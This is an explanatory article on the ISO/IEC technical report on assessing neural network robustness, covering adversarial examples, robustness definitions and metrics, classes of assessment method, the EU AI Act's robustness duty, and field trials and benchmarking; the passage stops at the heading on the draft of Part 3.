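# ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021, the international overview of how to assess neural network robustness

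## What the report is and the research behind it

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 is an international overview of methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, the computer models behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). Robustness means, roughly, that a system keeps performing as well when circumstances change. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two standards bodies, published the report in March 2021. It is the first part of the series *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021). It is 31 pages long, and its one-sentence scope is to provide "background about existing methods to assess the robustness of neural networks".

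TR stands for technical report, a type of document that collects information, such as survey data or an account of the state of the art, and sets no requirements. ISO describes an International Standard, by contrast, as providing rules, guidelines or characteristics. Because TR 24029-1 sets no requirements, nobody can conform to it or obtain a certificate against it. No auditor could check a supplier's claim that a classifier is "24029-1 compliant", although the supplier could properly use the report's vocabulary to explain how the classifier was tested.

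ISO and IEC work together on information technology through Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1). Its Subcommittee 42 (SC 42), which handles AI, first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's (2024) history of the subcommittee, SC 42 set up a working group on trustworthiness, WG 3, at a meeting that October, where it also approved the robustness project and confirmed Arnault Ioualalen of France as editor. SC 42 first aimed to publish the report in August 2019, then moved the date to May 2020 and missed it by about nine months. The German standards body still lists WG 3 as the group responsible for the report. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports that the subcommittee has 40 published documents, 61 active projects and 49 national bodies as full members.

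### Neural networks and ordinary software validation

ISO/IEC define a neural network as a network of simple processing elements joined by links with adjustable weights, in which each element applies a non-linear function to its inputs and passes the result on. Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025), in *A decade of adversarial examples*, write the usual element as y = σ(∑ wᵢxᵢ + b), where the xᵢ are the inputs, the wᵢ their weights, b a constant and σ the non-linear function. For example, with inputs of 0.5 and 0.2, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of −0.3, the total is 0.5. If σ replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the element passes on 0.5. If the second input were 0.9, the total would be −0.2 and the element would pass on 0.

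Engineers arrange such elements in layers, each passing its output to the next. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It compares the network's answers on a set of examples with the correct ones, measures the error, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce it. Modern networks can have billions of weights.

The committee deals mainly with two tasks, classification and interpolation. In classification, the network assigns its input to a category, such as labeling a handwritten digit as a 3 or a road sign as a speed limit. In interpolation, which the committee also calls by the more familiar name regression, the network returns a quantity, such as the distance to the car in front. Errors differ between the two tasks because a classifier is either right or wrong about an input, while an interpolator is off by some amount.

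Carmakers and aircraft builders have validated software for decades under documents such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles, which require them to justify the design, implementation and testing of every embedded program. In the report's introduction, the committee says that many existing methods do not apply directly to neural networks, because such networks are hard to explain and sometimes behave unexpectedly "due to their non-linear nature".

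A reviewer of conventional braking software can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it and test each branch. What a trained network has learned about pedestrians is spread across its weights, so the reviewer has no such lines to trace. Testers also cannot try every input, because even a small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms. They therefore work with samples, and a sample is informative only if a network that handles one picture correctly also handles almost identical pictures correctly. In 2013 a group of researchers showed that networks could not be relied on to do this.

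### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started with a picture x that a network f classified correctly and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give some other label l. They minimised ‖r‖₂, the length of r, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel staying within its permitted range. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so they used an approximate optimisation method. It succeeded on every sample they tried, for every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. They called such inputs adversarial examples. In one group, the network labelled altered photographs of quite different things as "ostrich".

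These adversarial changes can reduce a network's accuracy far more than random noise does. In tests by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still received the right label. A tester who checks a network only against random noise could therefore pass it while missing its worst failures.

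The examples also caused errors in networks they were not built against. Those built against a network with two inner layers of 200 elements caused an error rate of 20.3% in a network with layers of 100, where stronger random noise had caused no errors. Those built against the smaller network caused an error rate of 6.6% in the larger one. Some examples even misled networks trained on entirely separate data, so an accident of one training run is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

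*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas researchers at the time suspected they were too non-linear. In a model that only multiplies its inputs by weights w and adds up the results, changing the input by η changes the sum by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε, the sum increases most when every pixel changes by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n pixels and an average weight size of m, the sum then increases by εmn.

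The shift grows with n, the number of input values. With an average weight of 0.05 and a change of 0.01 per value, the shift is about 0.39 for a picture of 784 pixels and 75 for an input of 150,000 values. Random noise does not accumulate in this way, because its positive and negative effects cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks have the same weakness because engineers deliberately build them to behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train.

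Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed a way to compute the change η to a picture, the fast gradient sign method: η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)). Here J is the error measure used in training, x is the picture, θ is the network's weights and y is the correct answer. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction of change that would raise the error for each pixel, and the method moves every pixel by ε in that direction. This takes a single gradient computation instead of the search used in 2013. They tested the method on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, which makes a visible change but leaves the digits readable to people. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they trained the same kind of network on both altered and clean pictures, the error rate fell to 17.9%, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%.

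The method of altering pictures to fool a network has held up better than the linear explanation of why it works. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided a network's inputs into regions within which its output is exactly linear. If the linear explanation were right, a picture and its altered version should share a region. They did not, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The ISO/IEC introduction attributes unexpected behaviour to non-linearity, but the cause was in dispute when the committee wrote and still is. The introduction does not flatly contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, whose work the committee cites, since a network can be non-linear as a whole and close to linear near one input. Work on the causes has continued, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

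The number of known attacks and defences grew quickly. Trusov and colleagues cite a 2018 survey that identified 12 attacks on image recognition and a 2021 survey that identified 33, along with more than 60 defences. They divide the defences into heuristic and certified ones. A heuristic defence, such as training on altered pictures, works against the attacks its designers had in mind but tends to fail against others. A certified defence comes with a proof that sufficiently small changes cannot alter the result much. It requires heavy computation and often makes the network less accurate, and the proof covers only changes that are small under a measure chosen in advance. Proof tools for networks appeared in the same years, including Reluplex in 2017 and AI2 in 2018, and both were available to the committee when it wrote its overview.

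### What the committee made of this research

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 borrows most clearly from earlier research midway through its description of how to run an assessment. It states that systems that rely heavily on neural networks "bear built-in malfunctions" and that these errors "are not simple to 'fix'". It cites Goodfellow and colleagues for demonstrating the errors, and two later works for the finding that countermeasures help "to a certain degree only".

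"Malfunction" is a strong word in a document for safety engineers because it implies that the fault is in the product before anyone attacks it. Among researchers, Trusov and colleagues take a similar view. They find the word "attack" misleading because a person who exploits an adversarial example has only found an input on which the network had learned the wrong thing.

The committee also suggests that once a test has detected such an error, the system can signal a problem whenever it receives the associated input pattern. This would suit a defect with a recognisable trigger. It is hard to reconcile with the 2013 findings, in which every sample tried had an adversarial example close by, because a list of known bad patterns would never be complete.

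The report also has an annex on data perturbation, meaning natural or deliberate changes to a system's input. The bibliography suggests that the committee drew on a wide range of research for it. The Russian edition, GOST R 70462.1 (2022), prints all 100 entries, numbered in order of citation, so entries 54 to 87, about a third of the total, very probably belong to this annex. The first of these is by Szegedy and colleagues. Soon after come 13 works on cameras and what degrades their images, including shake, vibration, air turbulence and sensors flooded with light. Another 17 deal almost entirely with attacks on voice-controlled and other audio systems, including commands at pitches that people cannot hear.

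The remaining entries are just as mixed. Those on program verification go back to Tony Hoare's 1969 paper on proving programs correct and include work on checking avionics software. Others cover trials of face recognition for identity documents and at Stansted Airport's border gates, standards for software testing and its documentation, and a field test of systems that advised Irish wheat growers when to spray fungicide. Few researchers on adversarial examples would have compiled this list, which reflects the interests of people who want to know whether a product works and have seen products fail for many reasons.

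The report treats adversarial inputs as one of many kinds of changed circumstance. Its list of what evaluators should consider when gathering test data has six lines, and adversarial examples share one of them with "other examples that explore hypothetic domain extremes". The other lines cover matters such as the scale of the data, its diversity and the choice between real and synthetic material.

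Grouping these disturbances together is sensible. A car's camera will encounter fog and vibration far more often than it encounters an adversary, and an evaluator can measure how far performance falls under each of the three. But only an adversary searches for the pixels that matter most, so tests with natural disturbances reveal little about the worst case. An evaluator who reports that a network is "robust to perturbation" therefore has to specify which kind.

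### The report's standing today

The committee has not revised the text since 2021. ISO's catalogue lists edition 1 as published (stage 60.60) and shows no successor. SC 42 has instead added a second part on formal methods (2023) and is still drafting a third on statistical methods. In the proposal for Part 2, the drafters helped justify the new part by citing adversarial examples, which they called "serious vulnerabilities", and referred back to the first report for the properties worth proving. The business plan also mentions possible new work on robustness in language processing. That would fill a gap, because the newest research paper in the 2021 bibliography dates from 2020, before chatbots built on large language models came into general use.

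Several countries have adopted the report unchanged. Russia did so in 2022, under its GOST R label for national standards. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC followed in December 2023 through their joint committee on AI, and Slovenia published the European version in May 2024. A standards shop's entry for the report also lists identical editions from Australia (2024), Denmark, Spain and the United Kingdom. Adoption gives the text a national number and a local publisher but adds no requirements, so companies in these countries are as free to ignore it as they were before.

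## What the report means by robustness and how it sorts the methods

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 defines robustness in clause 3.6 as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". Performance means how well the system does its task, measured by accuracy, for example. According to a note, the report mainly deals with changes in the input data, but the committee kept the definition broad so as not to exclude hardware failure. For a network that reads road signs, the circumstances could include snow on the signs, a scratched lens or a faulty memory chip that alters some of the weights.

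### "Any circumstances" and the robustness goal

No system could meet this definition if it were taken literally. A sign reader, for example, cannot read signs when mud covers its camera. The committee does not take the definition literally either, since in clause 4.1.1 it expects evaluators to ask "To what degree is the system required to be robust?", which would make no sense if every system had to withstand everything.

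The robustness goal reconciles the two by applying the general quality in the definition to a particular system. It states what the system must withstand, how well, and by which metric evaluators will judge it. In the December 2025 draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, ISO/IEC keep the 2021 definition but call robustness a "general goal" with "multiple related properties" behind it.

The 2021 report gives an example of a goal that is too vague, which is that a trained network must be robust to inputs unlike its training data. The committee points out that a network could meet this goal fully or not at all, depending on the inputs. For example, a network trained to read signs in sunny photographs might cope well with rainy ones but fail completely on X-rays, even though both are unlike its training data.

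The committee then corrects the goal in three parts. The first repeats the original demand. The second limits the inputs to the same domain, the set of inputs or conditions the system was designed for, and allows both physically realizable and hypothetical inputs. The third refers to a list of metrics for networks that return a quantity: the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error), the maximum error, and the correlation between actual and predicted values.

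The repaired goal rules out the X-rays, but it is still incomplete by the committee's own definition. In clause 5.1, the committee defines a robustness property, for statistical purposes, as one or more thresholds applied to a set of metrics on some test data. The repaired goal has no threshold or test data, and it leaves open the choice of metric, which can decide the result. If a network that estimates distances adds ten metres to every estimate in fog, the correlation between its estimates and the true distances does not change, but its maximum error grows by about ten metres. A usable goal would be something like requiring that the root mean square error on photographs of motorways in fog exceed the dry-weather figure by at most half a metre.

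### Robustness, performance and stability

The definition requires a system to maintain its level of performance but doesn't specify how high that level should be. A traffic sign reader that is right 55% of the time in both clear weather and fog is perfectly robust to fog. One that falls from 98% to 90% would fail a test that allows a drop of five points, even though it is more accurate in both conditions. A robustness requirement therefore also needs a minimum level of performance.

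Robustness also differs from stability, the extent to which a system's output stays the same when its input varies. In clause 6.1, ISO/IEC note that a system can have either property without the other. Suppose a network that sorts pictures into two categories gets 90 out of 100 right. After someone adds noise to the pictures, it again gets 90 right, but the ten errors fall on different pictures. The network is robust to the noise because its performance hasn't changed, but it is unstable because it has changed its answer on 20 pictures. A pedestrian detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture taken at night is completely stable on those pictures, since no change to them will alter its answer. But it isn't robust, because its performance drops sharply when night falls.

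Stability is sometimes undesirable. One test in the ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 adds a positive phrase to the end of a text and checks that a mood-rating system becomes more confident that the text is positive, or at least not much less confident. A system that ignored the phrase would be more stable but would rate mood less accurately.

The committee nevertheless calls stability a "strong indicator for robustness" because it makes the outcome more predictable. Stability is also more practical to measure than performance, because an evaluator only has to compare the system's outputs before and after a change and doesn't need to know the right answers.

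The meaning of "stability" has narrowed since 2021. The first report treats stability as a matter of degree, while the draft of Part 3 defines it as the ability to produce "invariant output" under specified changes. The draft uses "sensitivity" for outputs that may vary within limits. The *Robustness guideline* (2025) from the Spanish AI agency AESIA illustrates why sensitivity matters when the output is a quantity. Its example is an AI-controlled insulin pump, which has to adjust the dose as readings change but must keep it within the manufacturer's recommended limits.

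### The three classes of method

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 sorts the ways of assessing robustness into formal, statistical and empirical methods. Formal methods prove that a mathematical property holds over a whole domain. They also include exhaustive checks such as model checking, which examines every state a system can reach. The other two kinds rely on observation. Statistical methods give reproducible measurements on specified datasets. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, so another evaluator repeating the assessment may not get the same result.

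The committee gives an example of the question each class answers, and of how that question changes when circumstances do.

| Class | Question about the system | Question when circumstances change |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Does it reach a target threshold, such as a maximum number of defective units? | How does the measured performance change? |
| Formal | Does it always operate within the specified safety bounds? | Do the new conditions still belong to the domain that the proof covers? |
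| Empirical | Is its behaviour satisfactory in the scenarios tested? | Does this still hold in other scenarios? |

According to the committee, none of these methods currently assesses robustness as a whole. Each provides "partial indicators", and evaluators need to combine several. Tests are unlikely to cover enough of the possible inputs to guarantee robustness, and proofs about large networks usually require approximations.

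The committee does not explain how to combine the indicators, and they can disagree. A system that reads road signs might keep 97% of its accuracy in fog, be proven stable on only 60% of the test pictures, and seem unreliable at dusk to experienced test drivers. Whether it passes depends on which result is decisive under the robustness goal, so the evaluator has to settle that before testing.

### Cases that test the scheme

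Suppose an evaluator takes 10,000 labelled pictures, alters each one with the fast gradient sign method at a fixed strength, and reports the network's accuracy on the altered pictures. Anyone with the same network, pictures and settings can reproduce the accuracy figure, so this is a statistical method. The draft of Part 3 also places adversarial testing in that class.

The fit is imperfect because the attack computes its changes from the network under test, so two networks are tested on different pictures rather than on one specified dataset. The evaluator could alter the pictures once, using one network, and reuse them to test the others. This would provide a common dataset but a much weaker test, since in the 2013 experiments pictures made using one network caused errors in other networks far less often.

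A network's accuracy under one attack is an upper limit on how well it would do against the worst possible changes of that size. Even if it gets 90% of the pictures right, a stronger attack might defeat it on all of them. An ordinary accuracy figure is a better guide to other pictures of the same kind, so a network that gets 90% of a representative sample of foggy pictures right will probably do about as well on other foggy pictures.

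A human tester who searches for failures by intuition is using an empirical method, since a second tester would try other things. But anyone can rerun the inputs that caused the failures, and once engineers save those inputs and run them against every new version of the network, they have a statistical test. A single failure can also answer a question that belongs to formal methods. If the property is that the system always stays within its safety bounds, one input that takes it outside them disproves the property, although observation could not have proved it.

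In the draft of Part 3, the committee does not clearly separate statistical from empirical methods. The draft includes an assessment of relevance, in which people examine which parts of an input influenced the output and judge whether that makes sense. ISO/IEC acknowledge in the draft that this interpretation is subjective, so by the 2021 criteria the assessment would be at least partly an empirical method.

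Randomized smoothing, developed in 2018 and 2019, is harder to categorize than any of these. It turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify a picture x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each, and returns the most common answer. Formally, g(x) is the category c for which f(x + ε) = c is most probable, where ε is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ for each pixel.

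A theorem guarantees that if f gives the winning answer with probability at least p, and p is more than one half, no change to x with Euclidean length below R = σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter g's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee holds because a small change to the picture only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds largely overlap, so an answer with a large majority in one still has a majority in the other.

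Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the evaluator estimates it by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "stop sign". With 99.9% confidence, p is at least about 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, which gives a radius R of about 0.57. In a picture of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly is about 0.02 per pixel.

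The step from p to R is a proof, and it covers every change within the radius, including those an adversary would choose. The value of p comes from a sample and has a 0.1% chance of being too high, so an evaluator who certifies 10,000 pictures should allow for about ten false certificates. Under the report's scheme, this is a formal argument with a statistical premise, and a reader needs both labels to understand what the evaluator has established. The guarantee applies only to g, and the original network f may be as fragile as before.

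Randomized smoothing is easy to confuse with another technique in the draft of Part 3, which estimates the probability that a random change within some region will make a network fail. An estimate of one in a million means that failures are rare, but an adversary may still find one. ISO/IEC call these estimates "not sound", meaning that they provide no guarantee. With smoothing, the evaluator guarantees that there are no failures within the radius, subject to a small, stated chance of error. The two distinctions in the 2021 report have no obvious category for this kind of guarantee.

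### Robustness as a legal duty

What robustness means has become a more pressing question since 2024, when the European Union adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, high-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit, and safety components in transport and robot-assisted surgery.

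The 2021 definition would not work as a legal test without changes. "Any circumstances" is much stricter than "appropriate level", and a court that applied it literally would find every system in breach. The definition is also narrower than the law in one respect. Recital 75 of the Act, which AESIA quotes, mentions mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something is wrong. A surgical robot that detects a faulty sensor and stops has not maintained its performance, but it has done what the recital describes. The draft of Part 3 is closer to the law because, under it, an organisation can achieve robustness by detecting a disturbance and handing control to a human operator.

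The Act requires accuracy as well as robustness, so a model cannot meet its requirements merely by performing equally poorly under all conditions. But the Act does not specify how much of either is enough. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that Article 15 sets objectives without parameters, metrics or thresholds, and that existing and planned standards do not supply them. They describe the 2021 report as "highly generic". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, aim to close the gap between the law's terms and those of machine-learning research.

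Tamponi and colleagues hold that a system's robustness depends on what must stay the same ("robustness of what") and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). An evaluator has to specify both, based on the use case, the data and the type of model. For example, a filter that selects videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shop's theft detector may raise false alarms as long as it catches most thieves. These systems need different metrics even before the evaluator considers disturbances.

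The report's main example compares two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. One network detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and the researchers tested it with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and the researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams compared the same metric before and after the change, but the tests otherwise had little in common.

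The example shows that researchers test similar systems very differently, but it is weaker evidence that those systems need different tests. A hospital that bought the kidney-cancer detector would also want to know how it performs on unfamiliar patients, so the tests may differ partly because of what each team chose to study.

As a remedy, Tamponi and colleagues propose standards in layers. General standards would define shared principles and terms. Standards for each domain would list the disturbances that matter there, their causes and ways to limit them. The European standards bodies would also run a repository of recommended tests, benchmarks and companies' experience, which could be updated faster than a standard. They point out that the European Commission's request to the standards bodies calls for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them.

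The 2021 report has a good defence against the charge of vagueness because it is only an overview. The committee states in clause 5.1 that the evaluation of robustness is "case-specific", because organisations and situations need different goals and metrics. A single threshold for all neural networks would have been wrong for most of them. Tamponi and colleagues agree that evaluation is case-specific, and they illustrate this with the committee's own example of a vague goal. They also call the report a harmonised standard, but it remained a technical report when CEN and CENELEC adopted it. A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that the EU cites in its Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The report was not meant for that purpose.

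Despite this defence, the criticism holds for a company that has to comply with Article 15. The proposed repository would help such a company only partly, because its contents would be informative and following them would bring no presumption of conformity. The draft of Part 3, dated a month after *Lost in Vagueness*, requires organisations to define the domain, choose the threshold before the assessment and justify the choice in writing, all of which an auditor could check. But the draft contains no numbers, so a company could allow a drop of 30 points, write a justification and still follow the procedure. Where a failure could injure someone, domain-specific standards would still have to set the largest acceptable drop.

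### The European standard and the date of the duty

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy and robustness as separate items in its request to CEN and CENELEC, but the standards bodies at first combined them in one document. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* records that work on this draft European standard, prEN 18229-2, began in May 2025. The Serbian standards body, ISS (2025), lists 6 January 2026 as the end of the draft's comment period. In December 2025 AESIA told Spanish companies that this document would be the foundational standard for assessing both properties.

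By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency and included no part on accuracy or robustness among the major projects. According to DIN, the German standards body, two new projects began on 4 August 2026, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness. DIN's catalogue still shows the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary that describes transparency, so the draft it dates to January 2027 is very probably the one on transparency.

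The duty will also come later than planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was in force by the end of July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028. Late standards were one reason for the delay. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes a wish for companies to have the standards they need before the requirements apply.

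The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had appeared. The robustness project started less than 16 months before companies' first compliance deadline. If it is also late, companies will have to choose their own robustness goals and defend them to the authorities without a presumption in their favour.

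## Statistical and empirical methods: judging robustness by testing

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 describes a six-step workflow for determining whether a system meets its robustness goal. The evaluator first states the goal and picks the metrics that will serve as criteria for the final decision. The second step is to plan the tests and write a testing protocol that covers their rationale, design, planned analysis and record-keeping. The evaluator then runs the tests in the real world, in simulation or both, analyses the outcomes with the chosen metrics, and interprets the results. In the sixth step, the evaluator decides whether the system has met the goal and, if it hasn't, returns to whichever earlier step was deficient.

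The committee refers readers to ISO 14155, a standard for clinical studies of medical devices, for what the protocol should contain. The comparison is apt because medical researchers write down their analysis before they see the data, so they can't pick the one that makes the product look best. But the committee weakens this safeguard by suggesting that evaluators return to an earlier step after a failure and add goals or change metrics, among other remedies. Changing a metric is legitimate if the original was a poor choice, but an evaluator who keeps making changes will eventually get a pass. If an inadequate system has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. The evaluator should therefore record every attempt and use fresh test data for each.

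### Data, settings and metrics

A statistical assessment requires choosing the test data, the setting of the model, the metric and the decision rule. The data should cover the conditions of interest, and may come from measurements or simulation. The committee knows of no general method for checking that a dataset is relevant, and says that this often depends on human judgement. The setting matters because engineers often store a network's weights less precisely to fit it onto a small chip, so a laboratory test of the full-precision network does not establish how the version installed in a car will behave.

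The committee lists several families of metrics. For networks that output a number, the metrics measure the size of the errors. For classifiers, they range from counts of right and wrong answers to curves showing how the balance between missed cases and false alarms shifts as the decision threshold changes. The committee also names metrics for particular tasks, such as machine translation, but leaves them out of scope.

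Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is the most familiar of these metrics, but it can be badly misleading when one category is rare. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 eyes, of which 50 are diseased. A network that detects 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 healthy eyes has an accuracy of 89.5%. Labeling every eye "healthy" would give a higher accuracy, 95%, while detecting no disease.

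Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the percentage of correct answers in each category. The first network gets 80% of the diseased eyes and 90% of the healthy ones right, so its balanced accuracy is 85%. The second gets none of the diseased eyes and all of the healthy ones right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four possible outcomes: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). Its formula is

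MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

The MCC runs from −1, when every answer is wrong, through 0, when answers are unrelated to the truth, to 1, when every answer is right. The key beneath the committee's version of the formula mistakenly describes the count of true negatives as "the number of false negatives". For the first network the MCC is about 0.45, much less flattering than 85%, because only 40 of the network's 135 alarms are real. For the second network the formula divides zero by zero, and by convention the result is 0.

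A poorly chosen metric can reverse the result of a robustness test. Suppose poor lighting makes the first network answer "healthy" every time. Its accuracy rises from 89.5% to 95%, while its balanced accuracy falls from 85% to 50%. An evaluator who looks only at accuracy would conclude that poor lighting helps.

The MCC has a different weakness, which is that it changes with the proportion of diseased eyes. If half the eyes were diseased and the network kept the same success rates, its MCC would be about 0.70 instead of 0.45. An evaluator comparing two clinics by MCC could mistake a difference between their patients for a difference in the network's behaviour.

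### The contrastive measure

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 explains in two sentences how to judge robustness from these metrics. The evaluator measures performance on a reference dataset and then on one or more datasets that represent the changed conditions. If the drop in performance is "sufficiently low", the system counts as robust. The document gives no threshold for this contrastive measure and calls for "an appropriate statistical test" without naming one.

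The choice of test matters. Suppose a network that reads road signs is right on 95% of 1,000 clear images and 91% of 1,000 different foggy ones, and the goal allows a drop of at most 5 points. The measured drop of 4 points is within that limit, but another 2,000 images would give a slightly different figure, so the evaluator needs to know how large the true drop could plausibly be.

The standard error of the difference is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000 + 0.91 × 0.09/1,000), or about 1.14 points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a margin of about 1.9 points, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the drop is about 5.9 points. A bound calculated this way falls below the true drop in only about 5% of tests. Since 5.9 is more than 5, the test does not establish that the network meets the goal, but it doesn't show that the network misses it either. With 10,000 images in each set and the same percentages, the bound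 is about 4.6 points and the network passes. About 3,500 images in each set would be just enough to pass.

Passing a network whenever the drop doesn't differ significantly from zero rewards evaluators for collecting less data. With only 100 images in each set, a fall from 95% to 91% is not statistically significant, yet the upper bound on the drop is almost 10 points.

An evaluator can also reach the same precision with fewer images by photographing the same signs in both conditions, or by adding artificial fog to the clear images. Suppose that in 1,000 such pairs the network classifies 50 signs correctly only in clear weather and 10 only in fog. The drop is again 4 points, but the upper bound is about 5.3 instead of 5.9, because both sets contain the same easy and hard signs. With 2,000 pairs in the same proportions, the bound is about 4.9, which passes. However, artificial fog may not affect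 a camera as real fog does, and no statistical bound accounts for that.

### Field trials

Even a large dataset contains only the conditions that somebody thought to include. Empirical methods help find conditions it misses, and the committee describes three: field trials, a posteriori testing and benchmarking. A field trial tests a new system in its intended situations, sometimes with a limited group of users. The bibliography, which GOST R reprints, includes trials of a telephone service for rail passengers, voice-activated home banking and a robot in a train station.

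It also includes a study of a Google neural network that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the network in 11 Thai clinics. They visited the clinics regularly over eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Nurses had previously sent photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist and waited up to ten weeks for a result. The network could in principle return one within ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

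In the clinics, however, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones, but the nurses often worked fast and in bad light. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours. The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists looked at the rejected images before anyone had to travel.

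An accuracy figure that covers only the accepted images would leave out most of this. Suppose the network rejects 210 of 1,000 patients' images and answers correctly for 90% of the other 790. Then 711 patients, or 71%, get a correct answer immediately.

The rejections may still have protected the network's accuracy. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on a trial in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Researchers screened 7,940 patients for inclusion, and specialists checked every image. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Since a network can stay accurate in the field and still cause problems there, a robustness goal for such a system should limit the share of images it may reject as well as the errors it may make.

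Interviews in 11 clinics can reveal a problem that nobody had planned to measure, but they can't show how common it is elsewhere. To find that out, an evaluator would have to count rejections across a representative sample of clinics.

### A posteriori testing and benchmarking

In a posteriori testing, people judge a system's outputs after it has produced them. The order of the bibliography suggests that the committee had machine translation in mind, since three works on evaluating it are listed about where the sources for this passage would be. A sentence has many good translations, so evaluators can't prepare a complete list of right answers in advance. To test robustness, they could have a system translate 200 sentences with and without typing errors, and ask bilingual judges to grade both sets without knowing which is which. Another panel might grade more strictly, but if each panel is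 equally strict with both sets, the difference in grades between the sets is still informative.

Benchmarking compares several systems on the same task and data. In medical imaging, this is often done through competitions. The committee cites *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018), which examined 549 tasks across 150 competitions. It found that an algorithm's rank often depended on which test images the organisers used, how they turned scores into a ranking, and which experts had marked the correct answers.

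For example, if algorithm A scores 0.9 on four images and 0.2 on a fifth, while algorithm B scores 0.8 on all five, B has the higher average (0.80 against 0.76) but A has the higher median (0.9 against 0.8). If the organisers leave out the fifth image, A wins on both measures. A's failure on that image may be the most important result for a safety engineer, but a ranking by medians would hide it.

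Later work reached similar conclusions. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2024) warns that an algorithm may win by chance if the organisers don't check how stable their ranking is. It also cites an analysis of 138 competitions, which found that the organisers of three had unknowingly used the same metric twice under different names. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) provides software for showing how uncertain a ranking is.

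The finding about experts helps to justify the committee's choice to class benchmarking as an empirical method. Anyone can rerun a program on a fixed dataset, but the "correct" answers in these competitions are matters of judgement. A high rank is weak evidence of robustness unless the benchmark includes changed conditions, and even the best of ten systems may be too fragile to use.

### What the draft of Part 3 adds

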